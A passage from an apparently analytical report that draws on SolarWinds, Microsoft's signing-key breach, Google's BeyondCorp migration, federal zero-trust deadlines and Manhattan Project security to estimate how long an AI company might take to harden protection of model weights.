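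CISA issued *Emergency Directive 21-01* on Sunday, 13 December 2020, when disconnection was the only known remedy. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the suspect versions of Orion immediately, and gave their chief information officers until noon on Monday to confirm in writing that they had done so. The order did not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

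CISA could set such a short deadline because it asked for so little at first. Agencies did not have to understand the attack, and could lose their network monitoring without stopping their other work. The order was also broader than necessary, since CISA established five days later that only some of the suspect versions contained the back door. According to TechRadar's *US government agencies told to patch SolarWinds flaws now*, agencies then had until 31 December to update any Orion software they were running or take it offline.

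In January, CISA set rules for using Orion again. If an agency had run a tampered version but could show that the attackers had done nothing further, it had to rebuild the Orion servers from scratch and reset every account the software had ever used. If the attackers had gone further, the agency had to keep the machines disconnected and consult CISA before rebuilding. CISA warned that even the clean version carried some risk, because the attackers had studied the code and might know of other flaws in it. They had also entered some networks by routes other than Orion, so an agency that complied fully with the Sunday order could still have Russian spies on its network.

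### Getting the intruders out

Removing the attackers took much longer than disconnecting Orion. Reuters' *Experts who wrestled with SolarWinds hackers say cleanup could take months* (2020) describes a case from earlier that year, when security specialist Steven Adair's team was clearing the same group out of a think tank's network. The team had nearly finished when it noticed that the hackers had broken back in and gone straight to the email system.

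In March 2021, less than three months after the order, CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, predicted to MIT Technology Review that full recovery would take the government 12 to 18 months, well into 2022. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later found that the work was slow. The government dissolved its special coordination group for SolarWinds in April 2021, while CISA and some affected agencies were still responding, according to GAO's January 2022 report, *Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2022). In passages quoted by House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022), GAO noted that several agencies still had unfinished actions under the order in June 2021. CISA had given agencies less than a day to disconnect the software six months earlier, but it was still helping those with evidence of further intrusion to remove the attackers.

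One cause was missing records. Six agencies told GAO that they could not generate and keep enough data to work out what had happened on their networks. An organization that doesn't know which accounts an intruder used has to distrust all of them, and it can't easily tell when the cleanup is finished.

### Rebuilding the SolarWinds production line

SolarWinds had a clean version of Orion by the end of December 2020, and the NSA confirmed that the malicious code was gone. But the company didn't unveil its new system for building the software until 22 June 2022, 18 months after the emergency order. It said the improvements had taken place "in an accelerated timeline over the past year", which suggests that it spent the first few months mostly on other work.

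SolarWinds' *Setting the new standard in secure software development* describes a system that creates the computers for each build task when they are needed and destroys them afterwards, so an intruder can't remain on them. The company builds software in a standard environment and again in a validation environment, which has no internet connection and is open to only a few staff. A third environment scans the product for security problems. The same source code should always produce the same output, so a difference between builds is a warning of tampering. SolarWinds also signs a record of every step and checks the records before release.

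SolarWinds's use of two separate builds would make the 2020 attack much harder, since the attackers would have to tamper with both in the same way. It would not stop someone who changed the original source code, because both builds would then include the change. SolarWinds's own assessment, in July 2023, was that the system consistently met or exceeded a proposed federal standard for secure software development.

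SolarWinds is a useful comparison for an AI company because it was rebuilding one critical system. It was also much smaller than Google or Microsoft, so company size can't explain why the work took a year or more. It had to redesign how it compiled all its products while still selling and updating them.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key

When people log in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft gives their browser a token, a small piece of data that works like a temporary pass. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and the email servers accept tokens with a valid signature. Someone who steals the key can therefore make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

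In May 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email this way, using a key created in 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off. Later that year it stopped replacing keys of this type because the manual process had caused a major outage. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts too. The Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals as victims, including the US commerce secretary. The attackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

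The State Department noticed first. It had paid for a more detailed log of access to its mailboxes and had written its own alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to catch unusual entries. The response then went as follows:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May | Earliest known access to mailboxes |
| 15 June | State Department notices unusual activity |
| 16 June | State Department contacts Microsoft |
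| 24 June | Microsoft invalidates the stolen key |
| 26 June | Microsoft realizes that the attackers are forging tokens |
| 27 June | Microsoft gives the incident its highest urgency rating |
| 3 July | Microsoft finishes its emergency fixes |

The intrusion may have begun before 15 May, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days and evidence of earlier activity could have been deleted. For the first ten days after the State Department's call, Microsoft assumed that the attackers had used an ordinary method, such as stolen passwords. An AI company could also lose time by assuming that an unusual theft was routine.

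Once Microsoft invalidated the key, the attackers almost immediately started sending phishing messages to regain access to the same mailboxes. This is unusually good evidence that the containment worked, because it comes from the real attackers' behavior. By 3 July, Microsoft had also replaced other signing keys, fixed the flaw that let a consumer key access business accounts, and improved its monitoring.

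Microsoft could not find out how the group got the key. It investigated 46 theories, including theft by an insider and a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 it said the group had probably taken the key from a file saved when a system crashed, but it soon realized it had no evidence that the file contained the key. It did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. Microsoft had blocked the route the attackers were using to get in, but could not be sure it had blocked the one they used to steal the key.

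The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Other cloud companies already had protections that could have blocked or detected the attack. Some had added them because of Operation Aurora, and Google's researchers linked Storm-0558 to the group behind that campaign. Microsoft therefore had more than 13 years of warning that skilled attackers were interested in login keys. The Board recommended that Microsoft publish a plan with specific dates and suggested that it consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features.

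### A second breach during the repairs

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve security across the company, on 2 November 2023. Later that month, a group from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the same agency that had attacked SolarWinds, broke into Microsoft's systems. The attackers tried common passwords on many accounts until one worked on an old test account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024), the account did not have multi-factor sign-in. From there, the attackers reached the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff.

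Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later (Microsoft, 2024). It promised to apply its current security standards to its old systems immediately, even if that disrupted the business, and said it had no evidence that the attackers had reached source code. In March, eight weeks after detection, Microsoft was still working on containment. It reported that the attackers had since used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems (Microsoft, 2024). Some of the emails contained passwords or other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. The attackers' password guessing had increased as much as tenfold in February.

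It would be unfair to judge a large security programme by its first month, but the timing shows a risk for any company that waits for a trigger before strengthening its security. Attackers can strike before the upgrade is finished, and they may have more reason to hurry once the company has announced it.

### What 34,000 engineers achieved

Microsoft expanded the initiative in spring 2024, after the Board's report, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*. *Securing our future* (Microsoft, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 person-years of work. A Portuguese press release from Microsoft (2026) put the staffing at the equivalent of 35,000 engineers.

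Some of Microsoft's early work was removing things it no longer used. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* says the company reported removing 730,000 unused apps and 5.75 million inactive tenants (separate areas of the cloud service for a customer or team) by September 2024. The old test account had been in a similarly neglected tenant. Deleting unused apps and tenants is quicker than rebuilding a system, but someone first has to establish that nobody needs them.

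Microsoft's repair of its signing system is easier to compare with a single project at an AI company. By September 2024, 15 months after the State Department's call, Microsoft had moved its login signing keys into protected hardware and automated their replacement. By April 2025 it had also moved the consumer signing service onto "confidential" virtual machines, which protect data even while a program is using it. In November 2025, Microsoft reported that it had moved about 95% of the machines for the business signing service. Repairing the system at the centre of the breach was presumably a high priority, but it was still not quite finished after 29 months.

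The progress reports give these figures for the wider programme:

| Measure | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in that resists phishing | 92% of employee productivity accounts | 99.6% of users and devices | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
| Stored credentials that could let an intruder cross between separate environments: share isolated | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |
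| Status of objectives | 5 of 28 nearing completion, 11 with significant progress | 5 of 28 nearing completion, 12 with significant progress | 3 at target, 3 nearing completion, 12 with significant progress |

Microsoft's sign-in figures look excellent, though the company changed what it was counting. The 0.03% still unprotected in July 2026 would be 300 pairs in every million, and the Russian attackers needed only one account. That account was left over from testing, and a count of employees' accounts could easily miss it. A coverage percentage doesn't mean much until a company has found all its accounts.

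Microsoft was further from finishing other goals. It reported that in November 2025, just over 72% of its services recorded security events in the standard format, and its programme to reduce powerful access rights was 78% complete. It had put about 1.1 million cloud resources behind a new network barrier in "learning mode", which observes traffic without blocking it, but had enforced the barrier for only about 500,000.

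Progress can also appear to reverse when a company looks at more of its systems. Microsoft met its shortened deadlines for fixing cloud flaws 73% of the time in the April 2025 report and 72% in November, while it expanded the programme's scope. Outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from the expansion.

The latest figures are in *Securing our future* (Microsoft, 2026) and the accompanying *July 2026 SFI progress report* (Microsoft, 2026). After 32 months, three objectives had reached their target. The *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (Microsoft, 2025) listed 28 objectives. If that total hadn't changed, ten had not reached their target, come near it, or made what Microsoft considers significant progress. Engineering defaults stopped 83% of Microsoft's software pipelines from fetching components from unapproved sources. Microsoft describes security as work that is never finished,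 which is true, but it makes the completion date of this upgrade hard to determine.

### Days to contain, years to rebuild

The table measures the time to each step from the emergency order of 13 December 2020 for SolarWinds, the State Department's call on 16 June 2023 for Microsoft, and mid-December 2009 for Google.

| Step | Time since trigger | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies disconnect Orion | Less than 1 day | Deadline for agencies to confirm |
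| Microsoft invalidates the stolen key | 8 days | Containment that stopped real attackers |
| Microsoft finishes emergency fixes | 17 days | Fixes installed |
| Google makes first improvements | About 4 weeks at most | Company's statement |
| Several agencies still removing intruders | 6 months | Unfinished work |
| Microsoft moves signing keys into hardware | 15 months at most | New protection installed |
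| SolarWinds unveils its new build system | 18 months | Company's announcement |
| Microsoft moves 95% of business signing machines | 29 months at most | Partial coverage |
| Microsoft reaches its first three company-wide targets | 37 months at most | Completion by its own measure |

The quick steps all used something that already existed, such as a way to turn off a product or cancel a key. Rebuilding took longer because engineers had to design a replacement and move working services onto it without breaking them. Removing intruders took longer than the quick steps but less time than rebuilding, and how long it took depended heavily on what the victim could find out about the intruders.

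An AI company might move faster than Microsoft, which has decades of old systems and far more employees. Protecting one collection of model weights is a project closer in size to the work on SolarWinds' build system or Microsoft's signing service, which took between one and two and a half years. I'd treat that as a rough planning range for replacing a critical system still in use, rather than a minimum. Neither company had to stop all other work, and an AI company that did might finish sooner.

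Three companies are too few to support an average, and these three are hardly typical. Google and Microsoft could afford almost any security measure, and all three companies stayed in business and published accounts of their improvements. Companies also choose which percentages to publish and when to call a project finished. Neither GAO nor the Cyber Safety Review Board tested whether the rebuilt systems at SolarWinds or Microsoft would resist the same attackers.

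All three companies also acted after a loss, which probably made their leaders more willing to spend money and accept disruption than a worrying test result would have. But their staff also had to investigate the theft and remove the intruders. An AI company might avoid that work if its trigger came before any attack. The cases can't show which effect is larger.

Some preparation has to come before a breach. When the Commerce Department learned in June 2023 that it was a victim, Microsoft switched on detailed logging, but the logs covered only events from then on. The State Department had already bought the same logging, so it could look back at what the attackers had done.

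## Zero-trust migrations and government security deadlines

Officials set public security deadlines for US government agencies and auditors examine the results, whereas a company repairing its systems after a breach decides what to publish and when to call the work finished. The most ambitious deadline gave civilian agencies until 30 September 2024 to reach an early stage of zero trust, a design that checks the user and device at every request. Google had already spent more than a decade on the same kind of change, and its engineers described the work in a series of papers.

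### One request, before and after

Suppose an employee opens her company's billing system from a laptop. In the older design, the company puts a firewall around its internal network and trusts the machines inside. At the office, her laptop is on that network and can connect directly to the billing server, along with many other servers she never uses. At home, she first connects to a virtual private network (VPN), which puts the laptop inside the firewall. The billing system may still require a password, but an intruder who takes over any machine on the network can also reach the server and look for a flaw that bypasses the password.

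Under zero trust, being inside the network no longer helps. Cittadini, Spear and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp Part III*, described how Google's version works. The billing system's web address now leads to an access proxy, a gateway in front of the company's internal applications, whether the employee is at her desk or in a café. Each request then goes through these steps:

1. The proxy confirms who the employee is through the company's login service.
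2. It identifies the laptop by a digital certificate. The matching secret key ideally sits in a chip that won't release a copy.
3. A policy service compares the user, the laptop and the application with the company's rules. One rule might stop poorly maintained laptops from submitting source code, while another lets a group of contractors use a single application.
4. If the rules allow the request, the proxy removes the employee's login credential and forwards the request over an encrypted connection, on which the proxy and the application have each proved their identity.
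5. The proxy logs the request and the information behind the decision.

The application can still apply finer rules of its own, such as which invoices she may change.

An intruder with a stolen Google password now also needs an approved laptop, and a hijacked laptop gives access only to the applications its owner may use. Google can also change its access rules quickly. After learning of a previously unknown flaw in plug-ins that shipped with Chrome, it wrote a rule that sent out-of-date browsers to a page with update instructions, and enforced it across the company within 30 minutes. A finished zero-trust migration can therefore make later threats much faster to contain, which is a good reason to start one before something forces it.

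### Why the inventory comes first

The policy service can assess a laptop only if the company has a record of it. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, called a device inventory the primary prerequisite for this kind of access control. Google gives each device a level of trust based on facts such as whether its disk is encrypted and whether it has the latest security updates. A laptop without a critical update might reach only the services that can repair it, and a stolen laptop can reach nothing.

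To list its laptops, Google had to combine more than 15 sources of data, which together typically sent about three million changes a day. The sources often identified the same machine differently. One system might hold the laptop's serial number, another the hard drive's number and a third the network card's. Records could also stop matching when technicians moved parts between machines or people made typing errors. Osborn and colleagues warned that mismatched records for a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications they needed.

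The company also needs a list of its applications, since each one has to move behind the proxy, and it has to know who uses them and how. Google found services still running that it had supposedly shut down. An organization that skips this work can either block every unknown connection, which stops people from doing their jobs, or allow them all, which leaves intruders a way in.

### Google's migration

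Google's own accounts give different dates for the start of the project, BeyondCorp. *Applying Zero Trust on Google Cloud* (Schmult, Raouda and colleagues) traces it to 2009 and Operation Aurora. *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017) dates it to 2010, while *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) says the old design's problems had become clear by 2011. The first paper, *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer), appeared in December 2014, when Google was already moving its internal applications to the internet.

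*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) is the most useful paper for timing. The migration team built a second network that already had the final restrictions, after considering closing off the old network one application at a time and deciding that this would be difficult to coordinate and likely to interrupt people's work. Computers on the new network could reach internal servers only through the new gateways, and the team moved each computer across once its owner could work that way.

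Google began the groundwork by putting a certificate on every device and setting up its network equipment to check the certificate before letting the device connect, which took years. It needed several more years before it could use its device inventory to decide which network each computer belonged on. To avoid outages, the team first ran the new decision system in an auditing mode, in which it only compared its choices with the existing ones.

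Meanwhile, the team studied how people used the old network. It recorded a sample of the traffic passing through the company's routers, then installed a simulator on employees' computers. The simulator let them work as usual but logged every connection the new network would have blocked. If a computer's log showed only permitted traffic, an automated system moved it to the new network. If not, the log identified the user and the service, so engineers knew which application to fix. Employees could also set the simulator to block the forbidden connections, and turn blocking off if something important stopped working.

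Most of Google's heavily used applications already ran in a web browser, which made them easy to put behind the proxy. Once they were behind it and the automatic process was on, Google moved more than half of its computers within a year. It then switched to moving everyone by default, one site at a time, with exceptions for people whose jobs depended on applications it had not yet fixed.

Moving half the staff to zero trust in 12 months is impressive, but Tishbi and colleagues reported that it took several years to get most of the basics in place first. The result doesn't show that an AI company starting from scratch could move half its staff that quickly.

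A company could migrate faster than Google did, though. Google worked hard to avoid disturbing its employees, who could postpone their own move if they had urgent work, and the project eventually accounted for only 0.3% of the problems that technical support handled. A company in an emergency could accept far more disruption. It could also buy products that Google had to invent, and it might start with the few systems that hold model weights instead of the whole workforce. On the other hand, few large organizations do as much of their work in a browser as Google did.

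### The difficult last cases

Some of Google's applications could not work with the proxy. A few could not present a device certificate, others used older methods of communication, and some accepted connections only from particular network addresses. Several had many users but no official support, and had worked only because the old network allowed almost everything. The remaining cases included parts of Google's financial operations and physical security, according to *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023).

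Google allowed exceptions so that this work could continue. Full-time employees could grant themselves one by choosing from a list of known problems. Google also left openings in the new network, available to any user, for printers, direct remote logins to other machines and an emergency chat system. It eventually closed them, but much later than the team had expected.

Part of the delay was technical, but much of it came from management. After the main migration succeeded, executives lost interest and the remaining work was underfunded. Google turned off the data analysis it had used to learn how people worked. Over time, more people had exceptions, in groups of up to thousands, and the BeyondCorp team understood their needs less and less. No single executive was in charge of all the affected departments. Gonçalves and colleagues concluded that waiting for teams to update their own systems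 would not finish the remaining work.

The old privileged network existed only in Google's offices, so many of its remaining users switched to a VPN to work from home during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021. Google then withdrew their access to the old network. This was a compromise, because the VPN still gave some trust to a network connection, but it let Google restrict the traffic and identify who was responsible for it. So many teams were able to switch once they had to that some of the earlier delay seems to have come from a lack of pressure.

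Google set up a dedicated team to deal with the rest, one group of users at a time. The team gave users months of notice and let them opt out temporarily if they explained what they needed. In June 2023, between 12 and 14 years after the project began, Google was still replacing the remaining uses of the VPN. Schmult and colleagues wrote that the company's move to zero trust took "nearly a decade to complete", but they must have meant the main part of it.

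The few remaining gaps can matter most, as with Microsoft's old test account. Google's exceptions covered systems that would interest a thief. An AI company could reduce this problem by giving every exception an owner and an expiry date from the start, as Gonçalves and colleagues recommend. It could also allow no exceptions for the systems that store its weights.

### Thirty days in 2015

The US government once tried to raise security across its agencies in a single month. In June 2015, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, disclosed that intruders had stolen sensitive information about millions of people. On 12 June, the federal chief information officer, Tony Scott, began a 30-day "Cybersecurity Sprint". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' information security, described the effort that October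 in its *Cybersecurity Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2015). Agencies had to fix critical flaws, search for signs of intruders, identify their most valuable data and reduce the number of privileged users, who have special powers over a system.

They also had to speed up the use of strong authentication, which for most employees meant logging in with a government identity card instead of only a password. The results for civilian agencies were as follows:

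| When | All users with strong authentication | Privileged users with strong authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarterly report before the sprint | 42% | 33% |
| End of the sprint, July 2015 | 72% | Nearly 75% |
| 16 November 2015 | 81% | No figure |
| Target for the following fiscal year | 85% of unprivileged users | 100% |

This is the clearest available test of a crash effort, because the government measured the same thing before and after. During the effort, agencies cut the share of users without strong authentication by about half, from 58% to 28%. Over the next four months they cut it by another third, to 19%. OMB again reported that 81% of users had strong authentication in fiscal year 2016, though it may have counted a different group of users. If the groups were similar, progress had stopped just short of the target.

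The increase may have taken longer than 30 days. Scott's White House announcement, *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century*, compared the sprint with the agencies' previous quarterly data. The trade publication CIO Dive dated the rise among privileged users from April to July, so some of it could have come before the sprint began. Agencies were also removing privileged accounts at the time. Deleting an account that had only a password improves security, but it raises the percentage even if nobody changes how they log in.

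Agencies also varied widely around the average. Thirteen of the largest reached nearly 95% for privileged users, while CIO Dive reported that ten agencies missed Scott's overall goal of 75%.

Above all, the agencies were building on an existing card program. President George W. Bush had ordered a common identity card in 2004, and by 2015 the government had more than 5.3 million of them, according to Biometric Update's *Federal agencies slow to adopt two factor authentication*. OMB had told agencies to use the cards for computer login by 2012. The sprint shows how fast leaders can extend the use of a device their staff already carry, once they make it a priority. An AI company could expect similar speed if it already owned the hardware keys and its systems already supported them. The 2015 figures are of little use for estimating how long it would take to choose, buy and install a new login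 system.

### Inspectors' findings after the sprint

Two inspectors general, who audit agencies from within but report independently, published their annual security audits that November. The Department of Transportation's results were partly good. In DOT Office of Inspector General's *FISMA 2015* (2015), auditors praised the department's "major success" with identity cards. The department reported issuing cards to every employee and setting up 98.3% of them for network access. It had also ended the waivers that covered 27,851 accounts the year before.

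But setting up a card for network access doesn't protect the applications behind the network. The department had not finished requiring cards to log in to individual systems, which zero trust depends on. The inspectors also questioned the aviation agency's data. That agency had reported complete success for its 46,355 ordinary accounts, the largest group in the department, so an error there could change the total considerably.

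OPM had strong reason to hurry after its breach, but *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (OPM Office of the Inspector General, 2015) found that it did not require multi-factor authentication for access to its systems. The agency had installed many better monitoring tools since the breach, but it still lacked a full inventory of its servers, databases and network devices, so it could not be sure the tools were monitoring all of them.

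The inspectors also worried about how OPM was rushing. The agency had decided to build a new technical environment and move every system into it. It paused formal security reviews of its existing systems until the move was done, which left up to 23 major systems without a valid review. The inspectors called the pause "an extremely poor decision" and expected the move to take many years. The same could happen at an AI company that starts a large rebuild after a trigger. Engineers may see little point in securing systems they are about to replace, even though a thief can use those systems until they are gone.

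### The 2021 order and the 2024 deadline

President Biden signed a broader order in May 2021, partly in response to the SolarWinds intrusion. It told agencies to plan for zero trust, and OMB set the details and the deadline in its *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), which it issued on 26 January 2022. Agencies had 32 months, until the end of fiscal year 2024, to meet goals in five areas:

| Area | Main goal |
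|---|---|
| Identity | Staff log in to applications through central accounts, with a method that resists phishing |
| Devices | The government has a complete inventory of its devices and can respond to incidents on them |
| Networks | Agencies encrypt web traffic and address lookups, and begin to divide their networks into isolated parts |
| Applications | Agencies treat every application as if it were on the public internet, and test it rigorously |
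| Data | Agencies are on a path to protect data by category, and keep logs across the organization |

Some of these goals are demanding, such as a complete device inventory, which OPM lacked in 2015 and Google found hard to build. Others require only a start, so an agency could meet the network goal by beginning to carry out a plan, with most of its old network still intact. OMB described the aim as "early zero trust maturity" and the strategy as a starting point. It gave agencies no new money at first, telling them to find funds internally for the first two years or seek them from other sources.

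In September 2024, about three weeks before the deadline, the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, told a conference that the 24 largest agencies were "all in the high 90 percent range" and that completion across the government had risen from 81% to 87%. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, noted that she did not define exactly what she was counting. The figures presumably measure completion of the strategy's list of tasks, not the share of computers, users or attacks covered.

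The two numbers do suggest something about smaller agencies. The largest 24 employ nearly all federal staff, so if the overall figure had counted people, it would have been close to theirs. Suppose instead that it was a simple average over 100 agencies and that the largest 24 averaged 97%. The other 76 would then have averaged

(87 − 0.24 × 97) / 0.76 ≈ 84%.

Small agencies hold less data, but they often share systems with large ones. Sean Connelly, who had led zero-trust work at CISA, told MeriTalk that Martorana's report was very positive about momentum in identity and networks. He expected agencies with old systems to keep struggling, especially when the systems were critical.

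In November 2022 the Defense Department gave its organizations until 30 September 2027 to complete the 91 activities that make up its "target level" of zero trust. That allows nearly five years, compared with 32 months for the civilian agencies. As of December 2026 the deadline is still ten months away, so the five years is the department's estimate, and how long the work actually takes is not yet known.

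### What GAO counted

GAO has examined the 2021 order in several ways, with very different results. The most favorable is in *Implementation of Executive Order Requirements Is Essential to Address Key Actions* (2024), which examined 55 leadership and oversight requirements. By March 2024, less than three years after the order, agencies had fully completed 49 of them and partly completed five, and one no longer applied. These were mostly tasks for CISA, NIST and OMB, such as writing guidance for other agencies, so their completion does not show that any other agency had followed the guidance.

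After missing logs slowed the response to the SolarWinds breach, OMB gave agencies two years to reach an advanced standard of event logging. A GAO audit published in December 2023 found that 20 of 23 large agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline, and 17 of those were still at the lowest of the four levels.

The most recent audit, GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), covers a monitoring programme that began in 2012, nine years before the order. The programme's tools find the devices on an agency's network and check how secure they are, and agencies must use it to build the inventories that the zero-trust strategy requires. GAO had estimated its cost at about $10 billion through 2031. Officials at 22 of the 23 agencies said the programme had helped them reduce their exposure to attack, but 21 agencies had not fully implemented its network security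 and data protection features, and several were waiting for guidance from CISA. Seven agencies said data errors were interfering with automatic reporting, so staff had to correct records by hand.

GAO had reported a similar gap in August 2020. The three agencies it selected had generally installed the tools, but none had met all the key requirements for tracking its equipment. One of the three, the Indian Health Service, was still working on its hardware inventory in May 2025.

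| Programme | What officials reported | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Identity cards, Transportation Department, 2015 | 98.3% of cards set up for network access | Card login to individual systems unfinished; aviation data questionable |
| 2021 executive order | No single figure | 49 of 55 leadership tasks complete, but 20 of 23 agencies behind on event logging |
| Zero-trust strategy, September 2024 | High 90s per cent for the largest agencies, 87% overall | Nine months later, 21 of 23 agencies had not fully installed two parts of the monitoring programme |

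Martorana's figures and those in the last row could both be correct. The monitoring programme's features differ from the strategy's goals, which an agency may meet with other tools. The strategy also asked for only early progress on networks and data, where GAO found the most unfinished work. An agency could have completed nearly every task on the list while its new design still covered a small part of its systems. The share of systems behind the new controls is therefore more useful for planning than the share of completed tasks, which measures effort.

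### What an audit can establish

Auditors are more independent than the officials who run a programme, but they also depend on what agencies tell them. GAO's findings on monitoring came largely from a survey of the agencies. OPM's inspectors said they had no time to verify the reliability of some of the computer data they used. The Transportation inspectors tested more directly by checking the settings on a random sample of 762 computers. They estimated that 85% of the department's 83,621 machines met federal standards, give or take 8.6 percentage points.

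Even that careful estimate shows only that the right settings were present. A hacker might break into a computer with perfect settings, or fail to break into one with several mistakes. OPM's inspectors had warned for years about its poor security, but they thought the 2015 attack might have been impossible to prevent even in the most advanced network. Audits are better at finding missing or incomplete protections than at showing that an attacker would fail.

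Trying to break into a system is a more direct test of its security. The zero-trust strategy requires agencies to test their applications this way and to welcome outsiders' reports of flaws. Martorana's percentages and GAO's counts of finished requirements do not show the results of those tests.

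## Wartime security at the Manhattan Project, in factories and in Ukraine

The federal agencies that missed their logging deadline in 2023 had fixed budgets, peacetime laws and other work to do. A government at war can set many of those limits aside. It can take land, read people's mail and send a suspect employee to the other side of the world. If money, law and consent cause most of the usual delay, we should expect organizations to raise their security much faster in wartime.

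### Building security around the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs, began with some security measures already in place. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center, traces the first of these to 1939, when refugee physicists asked their American colleagues to stop publishing research on uranium fission. In April 1940 the National Research Council formed a committee that persuaded most scientists to hold back sensitive papers. From June 1940, the government's uranium researchers had to classify their documents, get security clearances and keep information in compartments, so that each person learned only what their work required.

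These rules were adequate while the work stayed in a few laboratories. But in 1942 the project began signing contracts with industrial firms and would eventually employ tens of thousands of people. The Army began taking over in June, chose a site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in September, and chose Los Alamos, New Mexico, in November. Scientists were working at Los Alamos by the following spring, and the project moved its headquarters to Oak Ridge in August 1943. The Army therefore had working sites in about a year. Its security organization took longer to build:

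| Date | Step | Time since June 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1942 | Army forms a small section for staff, plant and document security | Weeks |
| February 1943 | Project gets its own intelligence section | 8 months |
| June 1943 | Written rules limit what the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories may tell each other; government asks the press not to mention atomic energy | 12 months |
| Late 1943 | Regular mail censorship begins at Los Alamos | About 17 months |
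| February 1944 | Security becomes a full division under the project's district engineer | 20 months |
| May 1944 | A separate section takes charge of protecting information across all sites | 23 months |

These dates mark when the Army created an office or a rule, not when anyone tested it. They also aren't the earliest dates possible, because security grew along with the project. An unrelated cost-cutting drive prompted some of the work. The War Department decided to hand domestic counterintelligence to regional commands from January 1944, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had to move a key unit into his own organization to keep control of it.

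### How the closed sites worked

At Los Alamos, a barbed wire fence separated the laboratories from the homes, and the Army ran the whole site. At Oak Ridge, civilian guards and military police protected the reservation, which had security offices for each main production area. Workers usually knew only about activity at their own site, and many didn't know what their own building produced. Officials gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false explanation of the process.

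The Army also compartmentalized purchasing. It divided plant blueprints so that no one person would learn much from them, and it told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. Plant managers split orders for raw materials among several firms to hide what the materials were for. Censors checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for anything that might reveal the project. Editors cooperated voluntarily, but a few stories still got through in late 1943, including one in Tennessee about secret work on a weapon that might end the war.

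The project's counterintelligence unit had eleven branch offices, from New York to Pasadena. Its agents worked undercover in laboratories and plants, or followed suspects while posing as electricians, hotel clerks or gamblers. When the security division expanded in 1944, the Army transferred in 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from an existing pool of counterintelligence staff. An AI company would have to recruit such people, and in an emergency its competitors might try to hire them too.

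The Army also had powers that no company has. A company can fire a suspected spy, but it has little control over what the person does next. When agents identified suspected spies at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, the laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted some into harmless posts where it could watch them. One man dismissed from the Chicago laboratory was a reserve officer whom the Army had called up and sent to northern Canada. Security officials found highly classified material in his baggage, confiscated it and had him transferred to the Pacific.

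Groves could also overrule the people who checked backgrounds. He appointed the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to lead Los Alamos in February 1943, although Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance and many past links to Communist organizations. On 29 June an Army counterintelligence chief concluded that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance 16 days later because he considered him essential. The decision was quick because Groves accepted the risk while investigators still had doubts. An AI company that needs government clearances for its staff can't waive the checks, and has to wait for the government to complete them.

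### What compartments cost

Groves called compartments "the very heart of security" and thought they made people more efficient by keeping them on their own tasks. Many of his scientists disagreed. The physicist Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful at his old company, partly because he found the secrecy depressing. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because researchers who held different parts of an answer could not combine them.

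Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics, so his figure is probably too high, but Groves had an equally strong interest in defending the policy. James Franck, another physicist on the project, took a middle position, admitting that the Army had to be unrelenting about secrecy but saying it had wasted talent and precious time. Even a few months' delay would matter a great deal to an AI company in a close race, so its leaders might put off dividing information into compartments until a trigger forces them to act. By then, many employees would already know the most valuable secrets.

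### The spies inside

The first known leak to the Soviet Union came from the Berkeley laboratory. In October 1942, four months after the Army began its takeover, a Communist Party official advised a party member there to keep his job so that he could learn about the secret work. Investigators had learned of the leak by February 1943, the month the project formed its own intelligence section. Another scientist at the laboratory passed on information within about a year. In Chicago, a Soviet agent obtained considerable technical information before the FBI learned of his activities in April 1944.

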